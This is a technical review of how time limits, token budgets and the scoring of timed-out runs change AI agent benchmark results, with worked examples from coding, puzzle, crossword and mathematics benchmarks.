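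### Reasoning effort when the world keeps moving

Results from two benchmarks had already shown that more reasoning can hurt performance when time passes as the model reasons. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated smartphone with email, messaging, a calendar and other apps. Simulated time keeps passing while the model writes. In one task, the agent must message colleagues, then order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes.

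OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher on the benchmark as a whole as its reasoning effort increased, from 18.2% at minimal effort to 34.6% at low and 42.1% at high. On the time-sensitive tasks, its score fell from 5.2% to 2.3% and then to zero. When Froger and colleagues made the models' replies take no simulated time, high-effort GPT-5 rose from zero to 34.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 8.1% to 26.7%, reversing the order of the two models. GPT-5's zero mostly reflected slow replies. Some of the remaining failures may come from the harness, which makes one call at a time, while some tasks need several actions within a narrow window.

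*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three simple video games that advance at a fixed rate whether or not the agent has chosen a move. The gym measures time in tokens, so server speed doesn't affect the score. If no move is ready, the game applies a default action. In Snake, the default is to keep going in the same direction, which can run the snake into a wall, so it is less safe than rejecting a sample.

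An agent that planned at length averaged 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per move, and 0.05 when it had 4,000. An agent that always answered within the limit was unaffected by time pressure, but its score dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The same trade-off appeared within a single model. In the hard version of Freeway, where the player crosses lanes of traffic, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 with thinking on and 0.47 with it off when it had 32,000 tokens per move. The two modes tied at 16,000, and at 8,000 the model scored 0.10 with thinking on.

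Late answers lose value differently in these games. In the laboratory simulation, an acceptance keeps its full value until the deadline, then becomes worthless. In Snake, a plan goes out of date while the model is still writing it, because the snake has moved on. Wen and colleagues got better results by running a planner and a quick responder side by side and letting the responder read the planner's unfinished reasoning. Under the tightest limit, this combination averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the planner alone.

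Training may also help models decide when to stop thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Frogger and Snake in real time. Across different time pressures, their agents earned 33% more reward on average than the strongest baseline without such training, and 55% more on tasks unlike those they had trained on.

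## Coding benchmarks: pass rates among finished runs only

Suppose a coding agent attempts 100 tasks, finishes 50 before the time limit and gets 40 right. Its solve rate is 40%. An evaluator who leaves the 50 timeouts out of the denominator would report 80% for the same runs.

The 80% is how often the agent's finished work is correct, which helps someone decide how carefully to check a patch (a proposed code change) from the agent. The 40% is how often someone who hands over a task gets a correct result in time. The pass rate among finished runs is a poor basis for comparing agents, because each agent's rate covers only the tasks it finished. If an agent finishes only the ten easiest of 100 tasks and gets nine right, its pass rate among finished runs is 90%, but its solve rate is 9%.

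Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, study language models that answer mathematics questions under a token limit. They connect the two rates:

solve rate = share of runs finished × pass rate among finished runs

In the example, 50% × 80% = 40%. This multiplication is exact, unlike the shortcut in the laboratory study, because the pass rate is calculated only from runs that finished in time.

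The share of runs that finish and the pass rate among them both change with the time limit. If doubling the limit lets 30 more runs out of 100 finish, 12 of them correctly, the solve rate rises from 40% to 52%. The pass rate among finished runs falls from 80% to 65%, even though the agent still solves every task it solved before.

In one example that works the same way, Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One response gave 97 after 1,478 tokens, another gave 353 after 3,032, and a third was still testing small primes when it reached the limit of 4,096. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, only the correct response would have finished, so the pass rate among finished responses would be 100%. With the actual limit, that pass rate is 50%, although the solve rate across all three responses is one in three under both limits.

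The 80% also does not estimate the agent's solve rate with unlimited time. The 50 timeouts are right-censored, so the agent might eventually have solved anywhere from 40 to 90 of the 100 tasks.

### Tasks that every setting finished

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents with simulated users who have specific demands, such as a student who wants the fix explained or a shop owner who can't install software. To pass a task, an agent must get the software working and meet the user's extra requirements. The main score covers 100 tasks, and anything other than a recorded pass counts as zero. GPT-6 Astra leads with 48% at its maximum reasoning effort.

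An agent that runs out of time while working with the user gets no credit, even if the verifier later grades its work. If time runs out during preparation or final grading, the harness records an infrastructure error instead of a failed attempt. The main score still counts these errors, and tasks that never ran, as zero. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against reading the lowest scores, such as Kimi K3's 6%, as failure rates on fully graded runs.

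A slow model can score badly under these rules even if it does well on the tasks it finishes. To measure performance on finished tasks separately, the researchers compared each model with itself at several settings. In one comparison, they raised the reasoning effort step by step under the standard time limit. In another, they held effort at the maximum and allowed two or three times the standard limit. Each comparison included only graded tasks that the model had finished in time at every setting.

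| Model | Settings compared | Tasks kept | Pass rates on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium, extra-high and maximum effort | 69 | 29.0%, 46.4%, 40.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | High and maximum effort | 19 | 31.6%, 63.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Maximum effort | 31 | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 7 | 85.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Two and three times the limit | 72 | 50.0%, 52.8% |
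| GPT-6.1 Sol | Two and three times the limit | 76 | 50.0%, 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Two and three times the limit | 20 | 60.0%, 55.0% |

Opus 5.5's 85.7% pass rate is six tasks out of seven. The comparison excludes the other 93 tasks because at least one setting timed out or lacked a grade on each. A single slow setting can remove most of the tasks from the comparison, including tasks that the faster settings finished easily.

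These rates can be misleading when used to compare models. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Sol passed 63.2% of its 19 finished tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 40.6% of its 69. But GPT-6 Sol scored only 18% on all 100 tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol's score on all 100 would be at least 28%, because it passed 28 of the 69 it finished.

If the two figures for GPT-6 Sol come from the same runs, its 18 passes included 12 of the 19 tasks that every setting finished and only 6 of the other 81. This fits the warning by Wang and colleagues that "Completion is a selection criterion" and that the finished tasks may be easier or better suited to the model. They also say that models can't be ranked in a controlled way because the task sets differ.

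The finished tasks are not always the easy ones, though. At medium effort, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 31 of the 100 tasks and 20 of the 69 (29%) that every setting finished. On the same assumption about the runs, it passed 11 of the other 31 tasks (35%). At extra-high effort, the other tasks were harder for it, and it passed 32% of them, compared with 46% of the 69.

Restricting the comparison to shared tasks works better within one model, but the samples are small. Six of the eight models did worse at some higher effort level than at a lower one. GPT-6.1 Sol's drop from 46.4% to 40.6% amounts to four tasks. Wang and colleagues tested 33 pairs of settings and found one difference with a p-value below 0.05 (0.049), about what chance alone would produce. That difference was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests, so these results are not evidence that extra effort makes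 a model worse.

Extra time mainly helps runs that would otherwise time out, but the comparison of time limits excludes every task on which a run timed out. GPT-6 Astra's gain of two tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol's loss of three are therefore weak evidence about the value of a longer limit. GPT-6.1 Sol's apparent rise from 40.6% at the standard limit to 50.0% at twice that limit is also weak evidence, because the first rate covers 69 tasks and the second covers 76. Measuring the benefit of extra time requires the solve rate on all 100 tasks at each limit.

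Reporting the restricted result beside the unrestricted one lets readers see how much the selection matters. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports both in measuring how often two wrong answers to the same problem agreed, using Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On one mathematics benchmark, the smaller model had enough wrong answers to measure on 25 problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Reasoning raised the chance of agreement by a median of 0.133 across all comparisons, and by 0.124 when only problems that qualified in both modes were used, so the choice of problems explained little of the effect in this case.

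### Why low effort can win under a tight cap

Lower effort can produce a higher solve rate simply because the model finishes sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested this with OpenAI's gpt-oss models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off the recorded reasoning at 512 tokens and required an answer even if it was unfinished, so the test did not automatically score unfinished reasoning as a miss.

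Low and medium effort beat high effort in all eight comparisons, by 2.8 to 19.0 percentage points. Carlon and colleagues then sorted the pairs of runs by which of the two had finished:

| State of the two runs at 512 tokens | Contribution to the lower setting's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Lower effort finished, high effort still reasoning | +3.4 to +15.8 |
| Both still reasoning | −1.0 to +3.2 |
| Both finished | −1.5 to +0.1 |

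Most of lower effort's lead came from questions that only the lower setting finished. Comparing only the questions that both settings finished would have excluded these and shown almost no advantage for lower effort. That result would have been misleading for the 512-token limit, where lower effort was the better choice. High effort could be more accurate when it had enough tokens to finish.

How unfinished runs are scored also changes how large an improvement looks. In another test, Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritise an early answer. The share of runs that had finished correctly by 512 tokens rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. When unfinished runs also had to give an answer, accuracy rose only from 59.7% to 63.5%. Many unfinished runs could already choose the right option, so the first pair of figures overstates how much finishing sooner helped.

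Looking only at runs that are still going has the opposite selection effect. After 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-14B was still reasoning in 18.7% of its runs on a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy among these long runs stayed flat or fluctuated as the limit grew, though accuracy across all runs improved. Each increase in the limit left a different and usually smaller group of questions still in progress.

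Multiple-choice questions are much simpler than coding tasks, but agents can run into the same trouble. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, raising effort from low to high improved five of ten models and made no clear difference to four. The remaining model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. Its repetitive reasoning used up its 20-step limit, which it reached in 91.9% of its failed rounds. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports a milder version across four benchmarks and eight models. Higher effort often raised the overall success rate but could lose tasks that lower effort solved.

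Cutting off a model's reasoning can lower its score much more than training it to reason briefly. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9% when the researchers lowered its limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048, which cut off 93.3% of its outputs. Two versions trained to use about 2,000 tokens scored 61.0% and 62.3%. The low score under the tight limit therefore did not show that the problems needed longer reasoning.

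### The same patches under three scoring rules

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) asks whether AI companies' own harnesses solve more coding tasks than deepagents, a harness that works with models from several companies. The main experiment used 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted every task twice in deepagents and twice in their own company's harness. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 each attempted every task once, only in deepagents.

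The grading software produced 792 verdicts: 380 passes, 404 failures, seven timeouts and one patch that it could not apply. Arjmandi's published solve rates leave out the timeouts and the patch that could not be applied. The timeouts happened during grading and are separate from the runs in which an agent reached its own limit.

Counting the eight verdicts as failures changes the rates only slightly. GPT-5.5's rate drops by 1.25 points in OpenAI's harness and 0.6 in deepagents, which cuts the OpenAI harness's lead from 1.25 points to 0.6. Both Opus rates stay the same. Gemini's rate drops by 1.1 points and DeepSeek's by 0.5, from 19.7% to 19.2%. Arjmandi also gives a stricter rule that counts eight runs lost to infrastructure faults as failures. Seven of these were DeepSeek's, and the rule lowers its rate to 17.5%.

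How to score the 81 runs that reached the agent's 1,200-second limit matters far more. The harness stopped the agent, and the grading software then tested whatever patch existed. Twenty-two of those patches passed, but an early plan for the study would have scored all 81 runs as failures.

The published counts are enough to calculate both alternatives. The denominator in this table is every planned run, except in the last column, which leaves out runs that reached the limit.

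| Model and harness | Runs that reached the limit | Patch graded at the limit | Timeouts scored as misses | Timeouts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness | 1 of 160 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| Opus 4.8, deepagents | 32 of 160 | 50.0% | 43.1% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's harness | 0 of 160 | 54.4% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.5, deepagents | 7 of 160 | 53.8% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
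| Gemini 3.5 Flash, deepagents | 12 of 80 | 43.8% | 41.3% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, deepagents | 29 of 80 | 17.5% | 11.3% | 17.6% |

For Opus 4.8, deepagents leads Anthropic's harness by about 1 point if unfinished patches count, trails by almost 6 if timeouts count as misses, and leads by almost 5 if timed-out runs are excluded. All three comparisons use the same runs. Deepagents was slower, with a median of 596 seconds for completed runs against 392 in Anthropic's harness, so the treatment of timeouts affects it much more.

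None of these gaps shows which harness is better. The 95% interval around Arjmandi's published difference for Opus runs from a 10-point lead for deepagents to a 7.5-point lead for Anthropic's harness. Still, a reader who saw only one column could misjudge how much the scoring rule matters. Grading the patch at the limit suits a user who can take over unfinished work and test it, while scoring timeouts as misses suits one who needs the agent to finish without help.

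Slow runs can also go missing when a study publishes results before all its runs finish. A spending limit halted the main experiment at 454 verdicts. The interim solve rates for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were about 5 points higher than the final ones in all four combinations of model and harness. Arjmandi says this difference is consistent with the halt having excluded slow runs, but that two snapshots cannot establish the cause.

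DeepSeek's rate rose instead, from 10.3% to 19.7%. Thirty of its 80 runs ended in agent errors, and if those errors tended to come early, the interim results would have overrepresented them. Leaving out slow runs can therefore make an agent look worse or better, depending on how its quick runs end.

### Missing verdicts and unequal limits

Some agents lose credit by giving an answer that the grading software can't use. In *MATHLIBPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) asked agents to review proposed additions to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. All had passed the automatic build checks. The agent had to predict whether the version it saw was the one Mathlib accepted, or answer "uncertain".

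The two agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each reviewed 500 accepted versions and 500 that had not been ready. Xie and colleagues count an answer as invalid if it breaks the required format or exceeds the time limit, and they score both invalid and uncertain answers as errors. When given the most background information, Codex gave a valid answer 99.9% of the time and Claude Code 56.2%.

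Their published figures yield three different accuracy rates:

| Answers in the denominator | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Valid answers only | 52.1% | 44.5% |
| Definite verdicts only | 54.3% | 64.3% |

Codex has more than twice Claude Code's accuracy in the first row, but Claude Code is 10 points ahead in the last. Claude Code gave a definite verdict on only 389 proposals, compared with 958 for Codex. Claude Code may have been better at judging proposals, or it may have reached verdicts mostly on the easy ones. Its 25% doesn't show that its judgment is worse than a coin flip, because a coin flip would give a verdict on every proposal.

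About 36% of Claude Code's runs exceeded the time limit. With more time, its accuracy would have stayed at 25% if none of those runs had ended in a correct verdict, and risen to about 61% if all of them had. Codex's accuracy of 52% falls within that range, so we can't tell from the recorded answers which agent would lead without a limit. If the late runs had been right as often as Claude Code's valid answers, its accuracy would have been about 41%, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

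One agent's finishing times can't show how another agent would have done with a longer limit. Suppose an evaluator gives Codex 900 seconds and Claude Code 300, and every Codex run that finishes does so within 300. Codex gained nothing from its longer limit, because rescoring its runs with a 300-second limit would credit the same answers. Claude Code might still have done better with more time, and only new runs with a longer limit could show whether it would.

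## Crosswords, visual puzzles and other tests of whether timed-out runs needed more time

Claude Code's possible accuracy on MATHLIBPR covered a wide range because so many of its runs timed out. The same arithmetic gives a much narrower range when few runs time out, so an evaluator can show that the time limit hardly matters without rerunning anything. The evaluator has to do new runs to find out how much the limit matters if many time out.

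### What a count of timeouts can rule out

The most that a longer limit could add to an average score, if it only affects the runs that timed out, is:

largest possible gain = share of runs that timed out × (full marks − their current average)

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) report that only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. Those runs, graded on their unfinished work, averaged 20.7 points out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest. If every timed-out run had gone on to score 100, the overall average would have risen by 3.0 points (0.038 × 79.3).

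The benchmark has three tiers of difficulty. The last two columns here are calculated from the published figures:

| Tier | Runs stopped at five hours | Their average score | Average of other runs | Overall average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 3.1% | 39.2 | 48.6 | 48.3 | 50.2 |
| Full-Spectrum | 3.2% | 17.7 | 25.9 | 25.6 | 28.3 |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 6.4% | 1.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 13.0 |

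The real gain would probably be far smaller. If the stopped runs had scored as well as the others in their tier, each tier's average would have risen by about 0.3 points.

In the hardest tier, the bound allows the average score to double. It is more informative about the pass rate (the share of runs with full marks), which averages below 1% in that tier. Even if every stopped run had earned full marks, the pass rate would be below 7.5%, so the time limit can't be the main reason agents fail these tasks.

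The bound assumes that all the other runs would have ended as they did. That may be wrong if agents pace themselves to fit the limit, as the Claude models did in OWE-Bench. Extra time can also lower a score, because an agent that keeps working may spoil files that would have earned credit.

The share of stopped runs can also be small overall but larger in some harnesses. It ranged from 0.3% in OpenHands to 5.7% in OpenClaw, so more time could have raised the pass rate by at most 0.3 points in OpenHands and 4.5 points in OpenClaw. With GPT-5.5, OpenClaw passed 21.1% of tasks and Codex passed 24.0%. Determining whether the time limit caused that gap would require a separate count of stopped runs for GPT-5.5, because OpenClaw's 5.7% covers all the models that ran in it, including some slow ones.

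A time limit can affect one model much more than another. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested how well coding agents built on two sizes of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, resolved issues in public Python projects. The time limit ended 12.6% of runs by the larger model, 31B, and 0.3% of runs by the smaller, E4B.

More time could therefore have added at most 0.3 points to E4B's solve rate. Of the 3,212 unsolved E4B runs on Nguyen's workstation, 97% ended because the agent declared its work finished, usually after submitting a patch that failed the tests. When Nguyen tried to improve the agent, he changed its prompt, its way of editing files and its division of work, but not the time limit.

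31B timed out often enough to affect comparisons between its configurations. One public configuration solved 37 of 70 tasks and timed out on 13, while the highest-scoring configuration solved 44 and timed out on 7. If every timed-out run had solved its task, the totals would have been 50 and 51, so the time limit could account for almost the whole gap. The gap could also be due to chance, since the test comparing the two gave a p-value of 0.09.

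Nguyen also tried two variants of another 31B configuration with shorter limits. Timeouts rose from 3 of 30 runs to 7 and 11, and solved tasks fell from 20 to 17 and 15. One would expect this if the lost time mattered, but he had also changed other settings and ran the variants in separate sessions.

Even E4B reached its time limit in some runs of one later experiment, on a workstation that was also handling other work. When the prompt left out the model's earlier reasoning, 11.5% of runs ended unsolved at a five-minute limit, compared with 1.8% for the standard prompt. The solve rate with the shortened prompt was 2.1 points lower, or 1.3 points lower when Nguyen treated those runs as missing. Neither difference in solve rate was statistically significant.

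After removing the timeouts, Nguyen calculated a solve rate for each task and averaged the differences between the two prompts. Dropping the timeouts from the overall totals instead would have put the altered prompt slightly ahead, by 24.6% to 24.3%. If an agent never solves a task, dropping some of its failed runs leaves that task's solve rate at zero. The disagreement between the two calculations therefore suggests that many of the timeouts were on tasks E4B wasn't solving anyway.

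### A hint instead of more time

Sun and colleagues left timeouts out of their classification of failures because they considered a timeout to reflect the test's constraints, not the agent's reasoning. In *Visual Cipher Bench*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude nearly the opposite about their own benchmark.

The test has 40 puzzles, each made up of one to three line drawings. The agent must work out the rules from the pictures alone and submit one answer within 60 minutes. It can run code, but it gets no feedback on whether a guess is right, and a timeout scores zero. The best result, from GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, is 26.7%.

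Hong and colleagues suspected that agents were failing to discover the rules. For ten of the puzzles, they wrote a hint that stated the rule without giving away the answer. Three models tried each puzzle three times with the hint and three times without it, under the same time limit. The published accuracies and timeout counts imply these results:

| Outcome | No hint, of 90 attempts | Rule given, of 90 attempts |
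|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 11 (12.2%) | 46 (51.1%) |
| Wrong or invalid answer | 28 | 15 |
| Timeout | 51 | 29 |

A different hint, which explained how to represent the puzzle but did not state the rule, raised accuracy only to 16.7%. The large gain therefore came from knowing the rule, not from having more text to read. Stating the rule helped most on puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples, raising accuracy from zero to 85.2%. On logic puzzles, accuracy with the rule reached only 22.2%, so knowing the rule was often not enough.

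Hong and colleagues conclude that most timeouts happened because the agents failed to use the pictures to narrow down the possible rules, not because they lacked time. The hint experiment is good evidence that an hour is often enough for an agent that knows the rule. But Hong and colleagues never lengthened the limit, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about what an agent without the hint would do in a second hour.

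A hint that removes the need to search for a rule saves time, so it will reduce timeouts whether the search was close to succeeding or hopeless. Going by the counts alone, accuracy without the hint could have been anywhere from 12.2% to 68.9% if the 51 timed-out attempts had continued.

The researchers also read some of the timed-out runs. Some agents kept trying standard rules, such as cellular automata, that nothing in the pictures suggested. An extra hour would probably not have helped those agents. Others had found the right rule but were testing every combination of unknown values instead of using the puzzle's constraints to eliminate most of them. Each run had two processors, and a search like that might well have finished with more time or on a faster machine.

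The results at different effort levels are also a reason for doubt. Astra's accuracy rose from 5.0% at low effort to 26.7% at maximum effort, so more reasoning helped it find answers within the hour. Claude Opus 5.5 did best one step below maximum effort, scoring 21.7% there and 17.5% at maximum. Timeouts at maximum effort could explain the drop, but the difference is five attempts out of 120 and could easily be chance.

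A better test would run the same ten puzzles for two hours, with and without the hint. If the runs without the hint gained nothing from the second hour, the conclusion would be much more secure.

### Repeating timed-out calls with twice the time

In *DARMOK*, Chatterjee (2026) gave timed-out model calls more time. Darmok is a system for solving British cryptic crosswords, whose clues disguise a definition and some wordplay as an ordinary phrase. It sends each clue separately to several AI models, then retries the unsolved clues with letters from crossing answers. In October 2026 it solved all seven puzzles of the *Times* Crossword Championship without an error, faster than every human competitor in every round.

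Darmok stopped each call to its main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after 90 seconds. To find out whether that was too short, Chatterjee repeated 200 timed-out calls with a limit of 180 seconds:

| Repeated call | Number of calls |
|---|---|
| Answered in under 90 seconds | 48 |
| Answered after 90 to 180 seconds | 50 |
| No answer within 180 seconds | 102 |

Of the 98 calls that finished when retried, 48 did so within the old limit. These needed only a second attempt, and Chatterjee attributes their earlier timeouts to temporary delays at the provider. Crediting the longer limit with all 98 answers would overstate its effect, because only 50 needed the extra time. Any experiment that restarts timed-out runs has this problem, because it gives the agent another attempt as well as more time. Recording when each answer arrives, as Chatterjee did, is enough to separate the two effects.

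Most of the late answers were also wrong. Chatterjee combined the 50 with five earlier ones that had slightly exceeded 90 seconds, and only 21 of the 55 (38.2%) were correct, compared with 98.6% of answers that arrived in under 90 seconds. Doubling the limit therefore recovered between 16 and 21 correct answers from 200 timeouts.

Those correct answers came with about 30 wrong ones. The model gave the late answers a median confidence of 99 out of 100, so Darmok could not have used confidence to filter out the wrong ones. A wrong answer can do more harm than a blank while Darmok is still solving, because it puts false letters into the crossing words.

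Chatterjee thinks Gemini confidently makes up answers when it gets stuck for too long. The low accuracy could also come from the choice of clues, since most of the late answers were to clues the model had already failed to solve once within 90 seconds. The experiment can't tell these explanations apart, but either one supports the 90-second limit for this system.

Waiting longer would also have slowed Darmok down, because each round of calls lasts until the slowest one finishes or times out. In the final version's daily runs, Darmok took a median of 336 seconds per puzzle and spent a median of 86.5 seconds waiting for calls that never produced an answer. On a 16-puzzle test set, 207 Gemini calls timed out, but a later attempt or another model solved every affected clue.

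The same 90-second limit would have been a mistake for Claude Fable 5, another of Darmok's models. On ten days of puzzles, 11 of its 266 correct answers took between 90 and 150 seconds. Its accuracy in that range was 91.7%, or 11 correct out of 12. Chatterjee set the model's limit at 150 seconds.

Twelve answers are few, but they are enough to distinguish the two models' late answers, since the 95% interval is roughly 65% to 99% for Claude and 27% to 51% for Gemini. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude's clues had not been selected for an earlier timeout. In the laboratory simulation, late answers were worth more than on-time ones, so lateness by itself is a poor guide to quality.

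Another of Chatterjee's experiments shows that a system can time out less often without solving many more clues. Under the standard prompt, the model has to explain the wordplay as well as give an answer. On 463 clues, removing the explanation reduced Gemini's timeouts from 25.1% to 15.3%, or about 45 fewer. Usable correct answers rose by only 13, from 70.6% to 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy of the answers it gave fell from 98.5% to 90.1%.

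Chatterjee suggests that a model required to explain its answer keeps searching until it finds wordplay that fits, while one asked only for an answer is more likely to guess. The hint in *Visual Cipher Bench* also reduced timeouts, but it gave the agents knowledge they lacked, and wrong answers fell as well.

Some timeouts result from a slow server rather than a hard task. During the championship final, the text delivery speed of Gemini's provider fell by 72%, and 23 of the 30 opening calls timed out, compared with between one and eight per puzzle in the earlier rounds. Darmok's other models supplied 17 of the 30 final answers. The timeouts reflected a few minutes of slow service, so they don't show that Gemini couldn't solve the clues.

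### Four times as many tokens

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, ran a similar check on a token limit in February 2026 while comparing its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex. It had given Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of eight million tokens, and a harness that used tokens quickly might have run out too soon.

METR drew a solve curve for each agent from its existing runs, with tokens on the horizontal axis. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had no clear plateau, which suggested that a larger token budget might help. METR therefore repeated the test with 32 million tokens.

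METR's main measure is the time horizon, which METR (2026) defines as the amount of human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers calculate it by estimating how long each task takes a human expert and fitting a curve to the agent's results. The preliminary horizon barely changed when the agent had four times the tokens, and METR concluded that the token budget was probably not a major factor.

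METR's rerun is the most direct of these tests because the agent attempted the tasks again with the new budget. The result therefore reflects any change in how the agent paced its work, which a count of timeouts can't show. METR also kept the model and harness the same, whereas Anthropic's four-hour rerun of Mythos Preview used corrected tasks as well as a different time limit.

This comparison is imprecise. METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both budgets alike, so the change in horizon between budgets should be more certain than either horizon. But METR gave no figure for the change, and "barely changed" could include a modest improvement.

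METR's result doesn't conflict with the gains UK AISI found from a larger token limit, because METR's original budget was already close to UK AISI's higher limit of ten million tokens. Extra tokens can stop helping much beyond a certain point, and that point will differ between models and tasks.

A larger token limit probably helped in one of Chatterjee's tests. Gemini 4 Argon attempted each of the seven championship puzzles three times, with the whole puzzle in one prompt. In six of the 21 runs, it used up its limit of about 32,000 tokens by repeatedly checking its work. It solved the puzzle in the other 15. With a limit of about 65,000 tokens, it solved the three hardest puzzles in 7 of 9 runs. If all six earlier failures were on those three puzzles, it had solved them in only 3 of 9 runs under the smaller limit. Runs that look stuck in a loop may therefore still be worth continuing.

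### Why the end of a solve curve can mislead

METR's curve had no clear plateau, yet quadrupling the budget made little difference. This may be because the harness told the agent how many tokens it had left. An agent told that it is running low on tokens may submit whatever it has, so successes can cluster just before the limit, whatever the limit is. METR drew the graph partly to check for this clustering.

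A flat end can mislead in the other direction, so it helps to know how many runs were still going. If every run had already finished, as nearly all of E4B's had, the curve had to be flat, and a longer limit could matter only by changing how the agent works.

The more runs were still going during a flat stretch, the stronger the evidence that more time would not help. Suppose 30 runs out of 100 continued through the last hour and none succeeded. If each had a 9.5% chance of succeeding in that hour, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.905³⁰). The flat stretch is therefore compatible with about three more solutions in the next hour, which would raise the solve rate by about three percentage points.

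Even that estimate assumes that progress in the next hour will resemble progress in the last. An agent may spend hours building a program that passes no tests until its final part is in place, and its curve would be flat until it succeeded.

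## Software repair: when the fix is right and when the agent stops

So far, each solved run has had a single solve time. In software repair, at least three moments could count as that time: when the code first became correct, when the agent reported that it was done, and when the run ended.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. At 18 minutes it changes a line, and the code would now pass all of the benchmark's tests, which the agent can't see. It spends the next 13 minutes running its own tests and rereading the code, and at 31 minutes it reports that the bug is fixed. It then deletes its temporary files and waits for a background process, and the run ends at 36 minutes. The shortest time limit under which this run passes depends on the scoring rule:

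| What earns credit | Event that has to beat the deadline | Shortest passing limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code in place at the limit | First correct state | 18 min |
| Correct work that the agent has declared finished | Declaration | 31 min |
| A correct result from a run that has ended | End of run | 36 min |

Benchmarks use all three rules. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and *Agents' Last Exam* grade whatever exists at the limit. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the coding harness SWE-agent similarly submits the existing edits when its budget runs out. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that look for bugs in code, credits only final versions completed before the cut-off. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data science benchmark, marks a run that goes over the limit as a timeout, even if the agent has already saved a submission file.

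Under the first rule, the code also has to be correct when the limit arrives. If the agent in the example broke its fix at 22 minutes and repaired it at 27, it would pass with a 20-minute limit and fail with a 25-minute one. The share of runs whose code is correct at a given minute can therefore fall over time, unlike an ordinary solve curve.

### Work after the first correct patch

Most coding benchmarks test only the final patch, so their results don't show when the code first became correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) identified that moment by saving a copy of the agent's patch after every step. After the run, they tested each distinct patch with the benchmark's own tests. The agent never received the test results, so the measurement could not affect its work.

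They ran five models on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from public software projects. Most runs used the OpenHands harness, and one set used a simpler one, mini-SWE-agent. The main results cover two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, on 500 Python tasks (SWE-bench Verified) and 300 tasks in nine programming languages (SWE-bench Multilingual).

| Measure | Qwen3-Coder, Verified | Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual |
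|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median step of first correct patch | 30 | 34 | 38 | 50 |
| Median final step | 48 | 54 | 95 | 108 |
| Median share of steps after first correct patch | 35% | 37% | 60% | 54% |
| Correct patch broken, then repaired | 3% | 10% | 11% | 31% |
| Correct patch broken for good | 1% | 8% | 5% | 8% |

The first three rows cover solved runs, and the last two cover every run that reached a correct patch. Other models fall in the same range on the Python tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 took 54% of its steps after the first correct patch, and GPT-6 Luna took 36%. Qwen3-Coder's share was 37% in mini-SWE-agent, so the delay also occurs outside OpenHands.

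Suppose an agent reaches a correct patch at step 30 but doesn't stop until step 48. Under a 40-step limit, the run would pass if the harness graded the code as it stood at step 40, but fail if only submitted work counted. With gaps this large, two evaluators could apply the same limit to the same runs and report quite different solve rates.

Agents spent 48% to 63% of the extra steps on checks such as running tests, and another 15% to 29% on reading code. Not all of these steps are wasted, because an agent that can't see the benchmark's tests has to find out in some other way whether its patch works. No agent has the information needed to stop every run at its first correct patch, so the 35% to 60% is the most that better stopping could save in these solved runs.

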